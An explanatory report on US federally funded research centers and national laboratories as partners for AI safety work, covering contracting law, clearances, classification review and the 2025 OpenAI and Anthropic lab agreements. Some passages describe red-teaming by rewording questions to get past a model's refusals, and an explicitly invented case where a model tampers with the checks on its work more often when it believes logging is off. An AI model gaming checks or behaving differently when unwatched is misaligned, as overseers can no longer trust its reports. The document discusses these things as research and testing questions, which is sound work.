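# National laboratories and federally funded research centers as cleared partners for AI safety work

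## What are national laboratories and federally funded research centers?

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research institution funded by a US federal agency and run by an outside organization, such as a university or a company. The best known are the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Two of the oldest, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began in the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Other centers are units of MITRE and RAND, two nonprofit corporations that advise the government on engineering and policy. Many people at these centers hold security clearances and many also publish openly, which makes the centers natural candidates for AI safety work that touches on secrets, such as testing whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

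The government chose this arrangement partly because it had trouble hiring scientists itself. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, as Gallo explained in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), a background report for Congress. The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969, according to MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer*, and fell as industry and the government's own staff took over some of the work. A few centers, including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, became university affiliated research centers, which have similar long-term ties to the Department of Defense but more freedom to compete for contracts.

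### The legal definition

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, defines federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) in section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. At some agencies, a shorter version that the government publishes as *FAR Overhaul* has temporarily replaced this section, with little change in substance for FFRDCs. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* has required defense contracting officers to use the new text since February 1, 2026. Such rewrites are interim until formal rulemaking is complete, according to *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

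Under both versions, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. Its sponsor is the agency that funds it and is responsible for its overall use. The sponsor and the center sign an agreement that states the center's purpose and lasts at most five years. The sponsor can renew the agreement after a review, and often does. Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

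Unlike ordinary contractors, the center can see sensitive government data and other suppliers' proprietary data, and it can work with government employees, equipment and buildings. Much of the rest of the rulebook exists because of the access to suppliers' data, since a company will not willingly show its trade secrets to an organization that might later bid against it. An AI company would want the same assurance that the center won't compete with it before sharing its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can run and alter the model.

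A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning it can have no other business or relationship that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. It must act in the public interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not compete with private firms for federal contracts, except for the contract to run an FFRDC. The older policy text described part of this ban as something the government did not intend, while the rewritten text uses "must not". In practice, sponsoring agreements already included the ban as a standard term.

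The ban applies only to the center, not its parent organization, which can still compete. This distinction matters for RAND because only some parts of it are FFRDCs, according to the notes to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). A RAND report on AI may therefore come from a center under these rules or from another part of the corporation with different funders.

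All of a center's work must fit its purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. A laboratory with a large computing program could probably fit some AI alignment research under its existing competency. Making alignment a laboratory's basic purpose would take much longer, because a sponsor that wants to change a center's basic purpose must follow the steps for founding one: verify that existing sources cannot meet the need, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead and invite comments, notify the White House science office, and get the agency head's approval.

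A center can work for organizations other than its sponsor, including companies, if the sponsoring agreement allows it. Work for other federal agencies must also be work that the private sector cannot supply.

### Three types of center

As of February 2026 there were 41 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and Gallo counts 12 agencies that sponsor or co-sponsor them. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 and the Department of Defense 10. The official classification has three types. Research and development laboratories invent and prototype technology. Systems engineering and integration centers help agencies choose, specify and test complicated systems that other firms build. Study and analysis centers advise on policy and strategy.

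The table gives two examples of each type and their research spending for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), as reported in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026).

| Type | Number | Example | Operator | Sponsor | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratory | 26 | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Triad National Security | Energy | $4.08 billion |
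| | | Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Defense | $1.50 billion |
| Systems engineering and integration center | 5 | National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Defense | $1.50 billion |
| | | Aerospace FFRDC | The Aerospace Corporation | Defense (Air Force) | $1.39 billion |
| Study and analysis center | 10 | Project Air Force | RAND | Defense (Air Force) | $55 million |
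| | | Center for Naval Analyses | The CNA Corporation | Defense (Navy) | $110 million |

MITRE runs six centers, four of them for systems engineering. RAND runs four, all for study and analysis. RAND's centers together spent about $236 million on research, roughly a sixth of what MITRE's biggest center spent.

The 41 centers spent a total of $31.8 billion, 98.4% of it federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Businesses paid for $257 million, less than 1%. Twelve centers accounted for $25.5 billion of the total.

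Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Department of Defense from setting up new centers, Gallo reports, and it also caps the staff time the department may buy from existing ones. The department's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* puts the cap at 6,053 staff-years, including 1,148 for the study centers, and requests far exceed it. A new AI project for the Pentagon at one of these centers would have to compete for that staff time with work already in the queue.

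### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories (Department of Energy, 2026). Sixteen are FFRDCs, and the department runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with federal employees. The FFRDC laboratories are usually "government-owned, contractor-operated," meaning the government owns the facilities and signs a management and operating contract with an organization that hires the staff and directs the daily work. This arrangement grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb program, and the department credits the arrangement with much of the laboratories' lasting strength.

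Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, founded in 1952, is one of three laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that oversees nuclear weapons. The department owns the laboratory's 7,617 acres, and a contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, runs the laboratory. The engineering firm Bechtel, the University of California, BWXT Technologies and Amentum jointly manage the company, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026). The laboratory had 9,340 employees in October 2025, who work for the contractor and are not civil servants.

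Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had $3.71 billion in funding for fiscal year 2025, according to its *Lab at a Glance* (2025). Nearly two thirds, $2.38 billion, came from the NNSA's defense programs, which maintain the nuclear stockpile. The Department of Defense provided $380 million. The Energy Department's Office of Science, the main federal funder of open physical science, provided $118 million, about 3%. That small share is one way the laboratory differs from a large university department.

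Federal officials at an on-site field office monitor the contractor's daily operations. Each year the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) grades the company against set goals, as in its *Performance Evaluation Report* (2026), and the contract ties part of the company's pay to its performance. The most severe sanction is replacement. The department brought in a new contractor at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety failures, although the University of California was part of both the old and new management teams. By contrast, the University of California announced that the NNSA had extended the Livermore contract without competition through September 2031.

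Critics have called this supervision both too weak and too intrusive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has had Energy Department contract management on its list of high-risk areas since the early 1990s, though it has since narrowed the entry. In 2013 three think tanks with different politics, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, complained that hundreds of site-office staff were second-guessing decisions that belonged to laboratory managers. Gallo describes both complaints. The department has lately moved toward the think tanks' view. In August 2026 it issued an update to its laboratory directives that *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards 2026) describes as an effort to streamline oversight.

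### Clearances and Restricted Data

Laboratory employees can see classified information only if they are cleared, meaning the government has investigated them and approved them to handle such information up to a certain level. The Department of Energy grants two main clearances, Q for the most sensitive material and L for a narrower range. Even someone with a Q clearance may see only what their job requires. Normally only US citizens can get clearances, which rules out many AI researchers working in the United States. Buildings and computer networks also need approval, so an AI model has to run on an approved classified system before anyone can give it classified data.

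Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information on the design of nuclear weapons, and on the production and use of the nuclear material that fuels them, is Restricted Data. Most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever comes up with it, until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A correct and still-classified weapon design in a chatbot's answer would therefore arguably be Restricted Data too. This makes it hard for an AI company's uncleared staff to check whether their own model is dangerous in this field, because they do not know the right answers and may not lawfully be given them.

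The laboratories vary widely in how much of this they handle. Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, a particle physics center in Illinois, spent 98% of its research money on basic research in fiscal year 2025, compared with 6% at Livermore.

### Three kinds of AI work

When a laboratory announces that it is "working on AI", it could mean any of three activities. The most common is using a model to carry out the laboratory's mission, from simulating a warhead to drafting a memo. The second is security testing, which measures whether a model could help someone cause harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether its safeguards hold. The third is alignment research, which is work on making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and on finding out whether it does.

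A project counts as use if its result describes something other than the model, such as a material or a budget. If the result describes the model, the category depends on where the harm would come from. The project is security testing if the concern is a person who wants to do damage with the model, and alignment research if the concern is that the model will depart from what its developers and users want, with no malicious person involved.

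The distinction affects what a center can offer. Properly testing a model on nuclear weapons requires Restricted Data, so very few organizations can do it. Most alignment research requires close access to a good model and people who know how to study one. It doesn't require government secrets, so clearances matter only if the model itself is secret.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reported that it encouraged all its employees to use AI tools in their daily work in fiscal year 2025, and that nearly all have tried LivChat, its in-house text generator. This is a simple case of using AI, in which the tool produces a summary or a piece of code. The work may be highly classified and the tool may save a great deal of time, but using it this way doesn't show whether the model is safe.

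Weapons physicists might ask a model questions about bomb design, score how much its answers would help someone build a bomb, and reword the questions to get around its refusals. This is red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail or misbehave. It counts as security testing here because the harm would come from the person asking. The label is open to some argument, since a model that answers after its developers trained it to refuse has departed from their intentions.

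Deception is the borderline case between alignment research and security testing. Suppose a tester gives a model a task it cannot finish because a file is missing, then checks whether the model reports the problem or makes up a result. Nobody intends harm and the user wants an honest answer, so the test belongs to alignment research. If the tester instead asks the model to write emails that trick a bank's customers, the deception serves a human wrongdoer, so the test is a security test. If a foreign intelligence service had tampered with the training data to make the model lie to its users, the missing-file test would fairly count as both.

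The purpose of a test also matters. An agency might run the missing-file test once, before buying a model, just to learn whether the model passes. That still falls under the definition, since it checks whether the model does what its users intend, but it is limited research. In a fuller project, researchers would study why the model made up the result, and whether a change in training stops it from doing so or only makes it harder to catch.

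## How does work pass between classified programs and outside science?

Scientists in classified programs rely on people who have no clearance. Universities train their recruits, companies build their computers, and outside reviewers catch mistakes that a small closed group might miss. The National Academies' workshop report *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005) called contact with academic researchers critical to keeping standards high in classified research. The arrangements that allow this contact were built mainly for physics and engineering, but an alignment researcher who wanted to help with a secret AI model would have to use them too.

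### Bringing outside work in

The table gives the usual terms for five ways of working with a national laboratory. Individual contracts vary.

| Route | Who pays | Who owns inventions | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research agreement | Both sides, though the laboratory gives staff time and equipment, not cash | Each side owns what its own people invent, and the partner can license the laboratory's inventions | Both, usually after the other side has seen the draft |
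| Outside-funded work | The customer, in full | Usually the customer if it is a company, or the laboratory's contractor if a federal agency pays | Depends on the contract, and a company can often keep results private |
| Joint university appointment | The university and laboratory split the salary | Usually the employer that paid for the work | The researcher, after the laboratory reviews any work done there |
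| Visiting researcher | The home institution, or the laboratory for most postdocs | Depends on the visitor's agreement | The visitor, after the same review |
| Shared facility | The government if the user will publish, otherwise the user | Usually the user | The user |

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a company and laboratory staff work together on a project. Congress opened these agreements to contractor-run laboratories in 1989. The two sides can keep commercially valuable data from the project private for up to five years, and the government may use any resulting invention for its own purposes without paying. An AI company could lend a model to a laboratory this way and still own it. The agreement would need to settle in advance whether the laboratory could publish an unflattering result.

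A customer that only wants an answer can hire the laboratory through what the Department of Energy calls a Strategic Partnership Project. These projects accounted for $4.0 billion, or 17%, of the laboratory costs listed in the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The share was 29% at Sandia and 7% at Los Alamos. Most of this money must have come from other federal agencies, since less than 2% of research spending across all federally funded centers comes from outside the federal government.

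Joint appointments go back to the Manhattan Project. According to *Delivering Insight*, an official history of the weapons laboratories' computing program, the University of California ran Los Alamos, and later Livermore, for more than half a century, and scientists could hold posts at the university and a laboratory at once. Someone with both jobs knows the classified problem and the open literature, and can spot an outside result that would help, but may not be able to tell their university colleagues why it matters.

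Universities set their own limits on involvement in classified work. Under the University of California's contract rules, an agreement that produces no classified results may still count as classified if the lead researcher gets access to classified information or has to walk through a classified site to reach an unclassified one.

Foreign visitors face the most obstacles. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) described how the Department of Energy revised its rules on visits and issued guidance on sharing even unclassified information with foreign nationals, after allegations in the late 1990s that China had obtained weapons secrets. At the 2005 workshop, Miriam John of Sandia said there was a strong perception that the weapons laboratories' collaborations with outsiders had declined dramatically.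 Sandia had worked hard to keep its programs for foreign postdocs and visitors going.

Classified programs and outside scientists can also share a laboratory's equipment, sometimes by taking turns. Livermore moved its El Capitan supercomputer to the "closed side" at the end of March 2025, and its weapons teams then used it for the yearly assessment of the nuclear stockpile, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ASC Newsletter Volume 8 Issue 3*. Laboratories can instead offer remote access. FedScoop's *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals* described a laboratory server that gave approved researchers around the world access to controlled nuclear computer codes for projects that served US interests. Only 80 people had access at the time. A laboratory could put an AI model on a similar server so that outsiders could query it without holding its weights.

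### Money for work that no sponsor ordered

All of these routes need someone at the laboratory with time for the project. Most staff time is committed to work that a sponsor or customer has ordered. The main exception is Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), a pool of money for projects that the laboratories choose themselves.

The laboratory funds the pool by adding a percentage to its charges for nearly all its work. Staff propose projects, the laboratory selects among them, and the Department of Energy must agree to each one before it starts. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories in their early decades, allowed some research of this kind from the beginning. It wanted the laboratories to stay intellectually lively, respond quickly to new science and keep their best people. The department made the practice a formal program in 1985 and gave it its present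 name in 1991.

Congress limits the size of each laboratory's pool. A 2014 law capped it at 6% of the funds the department provides to the laboratory, and a later defense law set a range of 5% to 7% for the three weapons laboratories. In fiscal year 2025, those three charged between 5.5% and 5.9%, while Fermilab, the particle physics center, charged 0.7%. The pools spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 projects, two thirds of it at the weapons laboratories. The average was about $380,000 per project for the year, enough for a small study of an existing AI model but not for training a frontier model.

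The money comes with conditions. Funds that originate with the Department of Homeland Security, for example, must support that department's missions. Each laboratory also reviews its projects to check that defense, non-defense and homeland security customers each get at least as much relevant research as they paid for. An alignment project would therefore need a plausible link to a customer's mission. That link shouldn't be hard to find at a laboratory that plans to use AI in weapons work. The program also tolerates failure better than most sponsors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists support for high-risk research among its goals, and its annual report summarizes every project that finished that year.

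### Classification review and release

Work that leaves a classified program goes through a review. The details differ between agencies, but at an Energy Department laboratory the process usually runs as follows:

1. The author submits the draft. Cleared staff must do this before publishing on any subject that might be classified, even if they are sure the draft contains no secrets. The rule also covers slides, computer code and datasets.
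2. A trained reviewer compares the draft with classification guides, which list topics and state how secret each one is. Some guides are themselves classified. The reviewer also considers whether several harmless details would reveal a secret in combination.
3. If the reviewer finds a secret, the author can cut it, or the laboratory can keep the report in classified form. An official with the authority to declassify information can also decide that it no longer needs protection, but this is a separate and usually slower process.
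4. Other staff look for unclassified material that the laboratory still may not release, such as export-controlled technology or a partner's trade secrets. A customer may have a contractual right to see the draft too.
5. The laboratory assigns a release number, and the author can publish.

In 1997, reviewers of the Energy Department's secrecy rules considered equations of state, which relate a material's pressure, temperature and density. They wanted to keep these secret for the heaviest elements, including uranium and plutonium, and to release most of the information on lighter ones. They made an exception for any figures already classified and used in weapons calculations, because designers might have adjusted those figures to match secret experiments. *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?* (Paine and McKinzie, 2014, expanded from a 1998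 article) quotes the passage. A similar problem could arise in AI testing if a team tuned a detector of bad behavior on a secret model, because the detector's settings might reveal something about that model.

The public often learns that work took place but not what the results were. Livermore's newsletter item about El Capitan reports that weapons teams completed several sets of three-dimensional simulations and that these informed the yearly assessment. The item gives no results and ends with a release number.

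Reports that stay secret go into a classified catalog run by the Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), the Energy Department's publications office. Each record carries subject codes, such as the one for nuclear weapon data, and OSTI uses the most restrictive code to decide who can see the catalog entry itself. A cleared researcher in one field may therefore never learn that a useful report exists in another.

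The laboratories have their own reasons to publish. The 1997 review argued that good scientists would be more willing to make a career in weapons work if their peers in unclassified research could recognize their work. Stephen Younger, who then directed nuclear weapons technology at Los Alamos, added that nuclear tests had once settled technical disputes, and that without them the laboratories needed outside peer review to check whether they were as good as they thought. Both arguments would apply to a secret AI program, which would have to compete with companies for staff and have few people able to check its conclusions.

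If the real results can't be released, staff can publish work on an unclassified problem or dataset that resembles the secret one. The AI company Anthropic and the NNSA did something similar on a small scale when they used synthetic test data to develop a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. The largest precedent is a university program from the 1990s.

### The university alliances of 1997

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. In 1995 the Department of Energy started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to develop computer simulations that could help replace the tests. Its managers wanted other scientists to accept simulation as a source of knowledge on a par with theory and experiment, but they couldn't publish much of their work. According to *Delivering Insight*, they addressed this by paying universities to use the same approach on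 unclassified problems and publish the results.

The department explained the program to more than 40 universities at a meeting in Dallas in December 1996. The universities sent in 48 preliminary proposals by the count of Paine and McKinzie, or about 80 according to *Delivering Insight*. The lower figure is probably right, since Stanford News' *Supercomputer simulations may lead to improved jet engines under new DOE program*, written when the department announced the winners, also gives 48. On July 31, 1997, the department chose five centers:

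| University | Open problem |
|---|---|
| Stanford | Turbulence in jet engines |
| California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | How materials respond to shock waves |
| Chicago | Thermonuclear explosions on stars |
| Utah | Accidental fires and explosions |
| Illinois | Solid-fuel rockets |

These problems share many of the difficulties of simulating a warhead. Each involves interacting physical processes that range from very small and fast to large and slow. A method that works for a jet engine or an exploding star might therefore also work for a warhead.

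The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1997) reported that the program would cost $250 million over ten years and give the universities about 10% of the time on the laboratories' largest computers. Stanford's share was $20 million over the first five years. A second tier of 13 smaller projects began in fiscal year 1999, with typical grants of $200,000 to $400,000 a year, but budget pressure ended them early.

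The department gave university applicants background papers on the technical questions that interested it, and each center had a support team of scientists from all three weapons laboratories. The centers ran their own unclassified programs on the laboratories' machines and published their work. Every fall the laboratories organized a peer review of each center, and five of the seven reviewers came from outside the national laboratories.

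University researchers could not see the weapons codes, the classified data from past nuclear tests, or what the laboratories learned when they applied the universities' methods to warheads. The department told applicants that their proposals did not have to involve nuclear issues. Only cleared staff could judge how closely a stand-in problem resembled the real one, so a professor who knew that a method worked on a star might never learn whether it worked on a weapon.

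According to an official history, the program did well by its own standards. All five centers had working large-scale simulations by 2005, and an image from Chicago's FLASH code appeared on the cover of *Physics Today* in February 2002. All five universities also set up teaching programs in computational simulation, which gave the laboratories a supply of potential recruits. It is hard to judge from outside how much the alliances improved the secret simulations. The department evidently thought them worth continuing, since they ran until 2010, according to *University Partnerships*, a program web page, and the successor program set up nine new centers in 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Alliances* lists machine learning among the new centers' main areas of work. Judging by their titles, though, the centers use it for physics and engineering, and none studies how AI systems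 behave.

Critics thought the stand-ins were too close to the real thing. Paine and McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, pointed out that Caltech's proposal described no use for its research except nuclear weapons. They feared that open publication would spread weapons knowledge to other countries. Prager and Córdova Carrizales cite the same concern about today's wider stockpile research program in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (2026). The equivalent worry for AI is that publishing a test for hidden misbehavior could help someone train a model to pass it.

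Another objection is that partnerships with weapons laboratories could steer university research. In *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, Rohde (2026), a historian at the University of Michigan, warned that a computing facility the university plans with Los Alamos would encourage researchers and students to pursue questions relevant to the laboratory's weapons work. For alignment research, similar encouragement might be welcome if it brought more people into the field, but less so if they chose their questions to suit the laboratory's needs.

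### An invented example

This case and its numbers are invented. A cleared team at a weapons laboratory is studying a secret frontier model that writes software for classified projects. No sponsor asked for the study, and the team pays for it with laboratory-directed research money. The team gives the model programming tasks that it can pass only by tampering with the automatic checks on its work. The model tampers in 1% of runs when told in its instructions that staff read every log, and in 14% when told that logging is broken. The team wants help from an outside alignment researcher who has no clearance.

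The general statement that a model may behave differently when it believes nobody is watching would probably pass review, because researchers already discuss the possibility openly. The statement that this particular model does so is more sensitive, because it reveals a weakness that an adversary could try to exploit in a system the government relies on. If the classification guides did not cover AI behavior, the reviewer would have to ask a higher authority, and the draft might wait a long time. The most likely public version is a sentence in a paper or talk saying that the team became interested in the question through its own testing.

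**The method** has the best chance of being released. The team can describe how to write pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the model seems to be under observation, and how to compare the results. It can then run the test on a model whose weights are public and submit that study for release. The outsider gets a paper and perhaps the code. If the original tasks came from classified projects, the team would have to write new ones for the public version.

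The transcripts would almost certainly stay inside the classified program, because they contain details of the secret model's projects and output that could reveal its capabilities. The outsider could get transcripts from the public model instead. They could also send in analysis code for the team to run on the real transcripts, and receive a few summary figures once the figures pass review.

The model's identity would be the last detail to become public, if it ever did. Removing the name might not be enough to hide it, because a reader could guess the model from its size, its test scores or the date of the study. A company that had supplied the model under a cooperative agreement might object to publication even if the government did not.

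The outsider could learn all four things by getting a clearance and joining the team as a consultant or through a joint appointment. They would need a reason to see each item and could publish only what passed the same review. A foreign researcher would not normally have this option.

Suppose the outsider stays outside the classified program, runs the published test on several open models and finds no difference between watched and unwatched runs. The test may not work well on those models, or the models may not behave differently when watched. The outsider can't tell which, because they can't check the original result. The universities of 1997 were in a better position because turbulence follows the same physical laws in a jet engine as in a warhead, whereas two AI models trained on different data and in different ways may have much less in common.

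## What did the 2025 partnerships with AI companies set out to do?

In 2025 the national laboratories gained much more of the close access to good models that most alignment research requires. OpenAI installed a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and Anthropic offered its model Claude to everyone at Lawrence Livermore. Scientists from around the country tried both companies' models at an event in February, and in December both companies joined the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program to speed up science with AI. Judging by the parties' announcements, the aim was almost entirely to use the models. There was a little security testing and no clear case of alignment research.

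### OpenAI and the Venado supercomputer

The first agreement dates from January 30, 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised to work with Microsoft to put o1, or another model in the same series, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos built with Nvidia chips. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the installation. The figure of about 15,000 scientists in the announcement is the number the national laboratories host, not the number who would get the model.

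OpenAI listed six purposes for its partnership with the national laboratories: basic science, disease, energy, cybersecurity and the power grid, early detection of biological and cyber threats, and fundamental mathematics and physics. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) gave the same six on the same day but introduced the project as national security research. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, OpenAI also presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new Trump administration.

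In a separate discussion of nuclear security, OpenAI said it would support the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, after a selective review of the proposed uses. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would also consult on AI safety. This consulting is the only part of the agreement that might include alignment research. It would count as alignment research if the consultants helped cleared staff find out why the model makes up figures in a weapons calculation, but not if they only advised on which tasks to permit.

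The two organizations had already worked together on a safety project that assessed whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. OpenAI expected the new agreement to lead to broader security testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Venado also stands out because OpenAI handed over the model's weights. Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox report, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, describes how company representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a later model in the series. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the internet, and staff type questions at their desks much as anyone would with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was surprised at how fast people came to depend on it.

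Researchers with a model's weights can look at its internal workings while it answers, or retrain it and see what changes. They can't do either through a chat window. But the public accounts of Venado describe only ordinary questions and answers, so the main reason for having the weights on site may have been to keep classified questions there.

At first, scientists used the model for a wide range of research. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network, as it had always planned, which cut off several scientific projects. On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the classified machine for the three NNSA laboratories. The two applications it named were studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The second could mean checking that a model refuses to help make a biological weapon, which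 is security testing, or biosecurity more generally.

Other purposes were closer to everyday weapons work. In the same announcement, Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, said the agency was applying AI to diagnostic data, experimental design and facility operations. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI might help find a high explosive that is less likely to detonate when dropped.

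### Claude at Lawrence Livermore

Anthropic's arrangement with Livermore covered more people but gave the laboratory less control. In July 2025, Anthropic announced in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* that about 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff would get Claude for Enterprise, after what FedScoop also described as a pilot. This version of the chatbot is for large organizations and has extra controls, such as activity logs and limits on what each user can see. Anthropic described access to a service, with no transfer of model weights, and did not name a particular model.

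The network was probably unclassified. Anthropic described teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but this may only mean that some team members also do classified work.

Anthropic expected staff to use Claude to analyze data after nuclear, chemical or biological emergencies, advance fusion research, improve 3D printing, process biological simulations and write code for supercomputers. It also expected Claude to reduce routine paperwork. All of this work uses Claude as a tool, including the part of the biology work meant to detect biological threats faster, because the results describe a pathogen rather than Claude.

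Sandia had set up its own instance of a different company's model, ChatGPT, in a private part of Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of only buying a corporate license, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*. Staff could then ask sensitive but unclassified questions. This kind of arrangement gives a laboratory more privacy than an ordinary subscription without requiring the company to hand over the model's weights.

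### The February AI Jam

The "1,000 Scientist AI Jam" took place on February 28, 2025. OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) listed nine participating laboratories, including Argonne, Livermore, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Sandia was not on the list, but its staff joined Los Alamos colleagues in a group of nearly 250, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025). Scientists tried OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had launched that week. The companies provided access for the day and hoped to use the scientists' feedback to improve their models.

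Participants brought problems from their own fields. The instructions in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) encouraged teams of one to three people and made them responsible for recording their prompts and the models' outputs. Teams could also use other models for comparison if they added the full records to the shared collection. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports final totals of 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts.

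Of the three kinds of AI work, the event is closest to use, because the scientists mainly wanted to know whether the models were good enough to help them, not whether they were harmful. The fit is imperfect because the event's results describe the models. Anthropic presented the event as going beyond security testing such as its earlier work with the NNSA on nuclear risks.

Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* described the goal as learning how reasoning models might affect science and national security. An alignment researcher might still want the records of the 20,000 prompts. Experts can catch false answers in their own field, and in some cases a model probably invented a result or hid that it was stuck. Somebody would have to find those cases and work out why they happened.

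### The Genesis Mission

President Trump started the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. Its stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), put the Secretary of Energy in charge of building a shared platform from the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models. Some models would be trained for a particular field of science, and others would be AI agents that work with some independence on tasks such as testing hypotheses and automating parts of an experiment.

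The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges. The department eventually published 26, seven of which focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One would use AI to search the archive of old weapons tests, including handwritten notes and photographic film.

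Companies could take part through cooperative research agreements and other contracts. The order called for standard terms on sharing data and models, and it required strict cybersecurity, compliance with classification rules and careful vetting of users. It did not assign anyone to find out whether the platform's agents do what their users intend. The department must report to the president every year on the platform's status, scientific results and partnerships, but the order does not require the reports to cover the AI's behavior.

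On December 10, the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million in initial investments (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Eight days later, the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) named the first partners, including five developers of frontier models (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) as well as chipmakers and cloud computing companies. All 24 had signed memorandums of understanding, which usually record an intention to cooperate and leave the details for later. To qualify, an organization needed only to have a relevant project under way or to have answered a public request for information.

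The companies' descriptions are just as tentative. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described a framework for sharing information, with later agreements to cover any specific projects. It named fusion energy as one possible subject. Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership on energy, biology and scientific productivity that could affect all 17 laboratories. It said it "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Neither company offered model weights or committed to a particular model, network or number of users.

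### Sorting the stated purposes

The table covers what the parties said each arrangement was for.

| Arrangement | What the company supplied | Use | Security testing | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Jam, February 2025 | Access for a day | Judging how well models help with science and national security work | None | None |
| OpenAI agreement, January 2025 | Weights, delivered in May | Basic science, disease, energy, the power grid and cybersecurity, threat detection, mathematics and physics, nuclear security | Expected later work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Possibly the consultations on AI safety |
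| Venado on the classified network, August 2025 | The same weights | Plutonium aging, diagnostic data, design of experiments, facility operations | Probably the guardrails against biological threats | None |
| Claude at Livermore, July 2025 | Access | Emergency response, fusion, manufacturing, biology, computing, paperwork | None | None |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Left to later agreements | Scientific models, research agents, automated experiments | None | None |
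| OpenAI's Genesis memorandum, December 2025 | Left to later agreements | Fusion and other science | None | None |
| Anthropic's Genesis partnership, December 2025 | Access to Claude and engineers, if later agreements provide it | Energy, biology, scientific productivity | None | None |

Announcements are partly publicity, and a laboratory might do alignment research without mentioning it in a press release. But safety work is good publicity too, and both companies mentioned their security testing. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of the department's AI work, follows the same pattern. It lists testing against weapons and cyber threats, secure places to test new AI tools, and assessments of how good models are at science.

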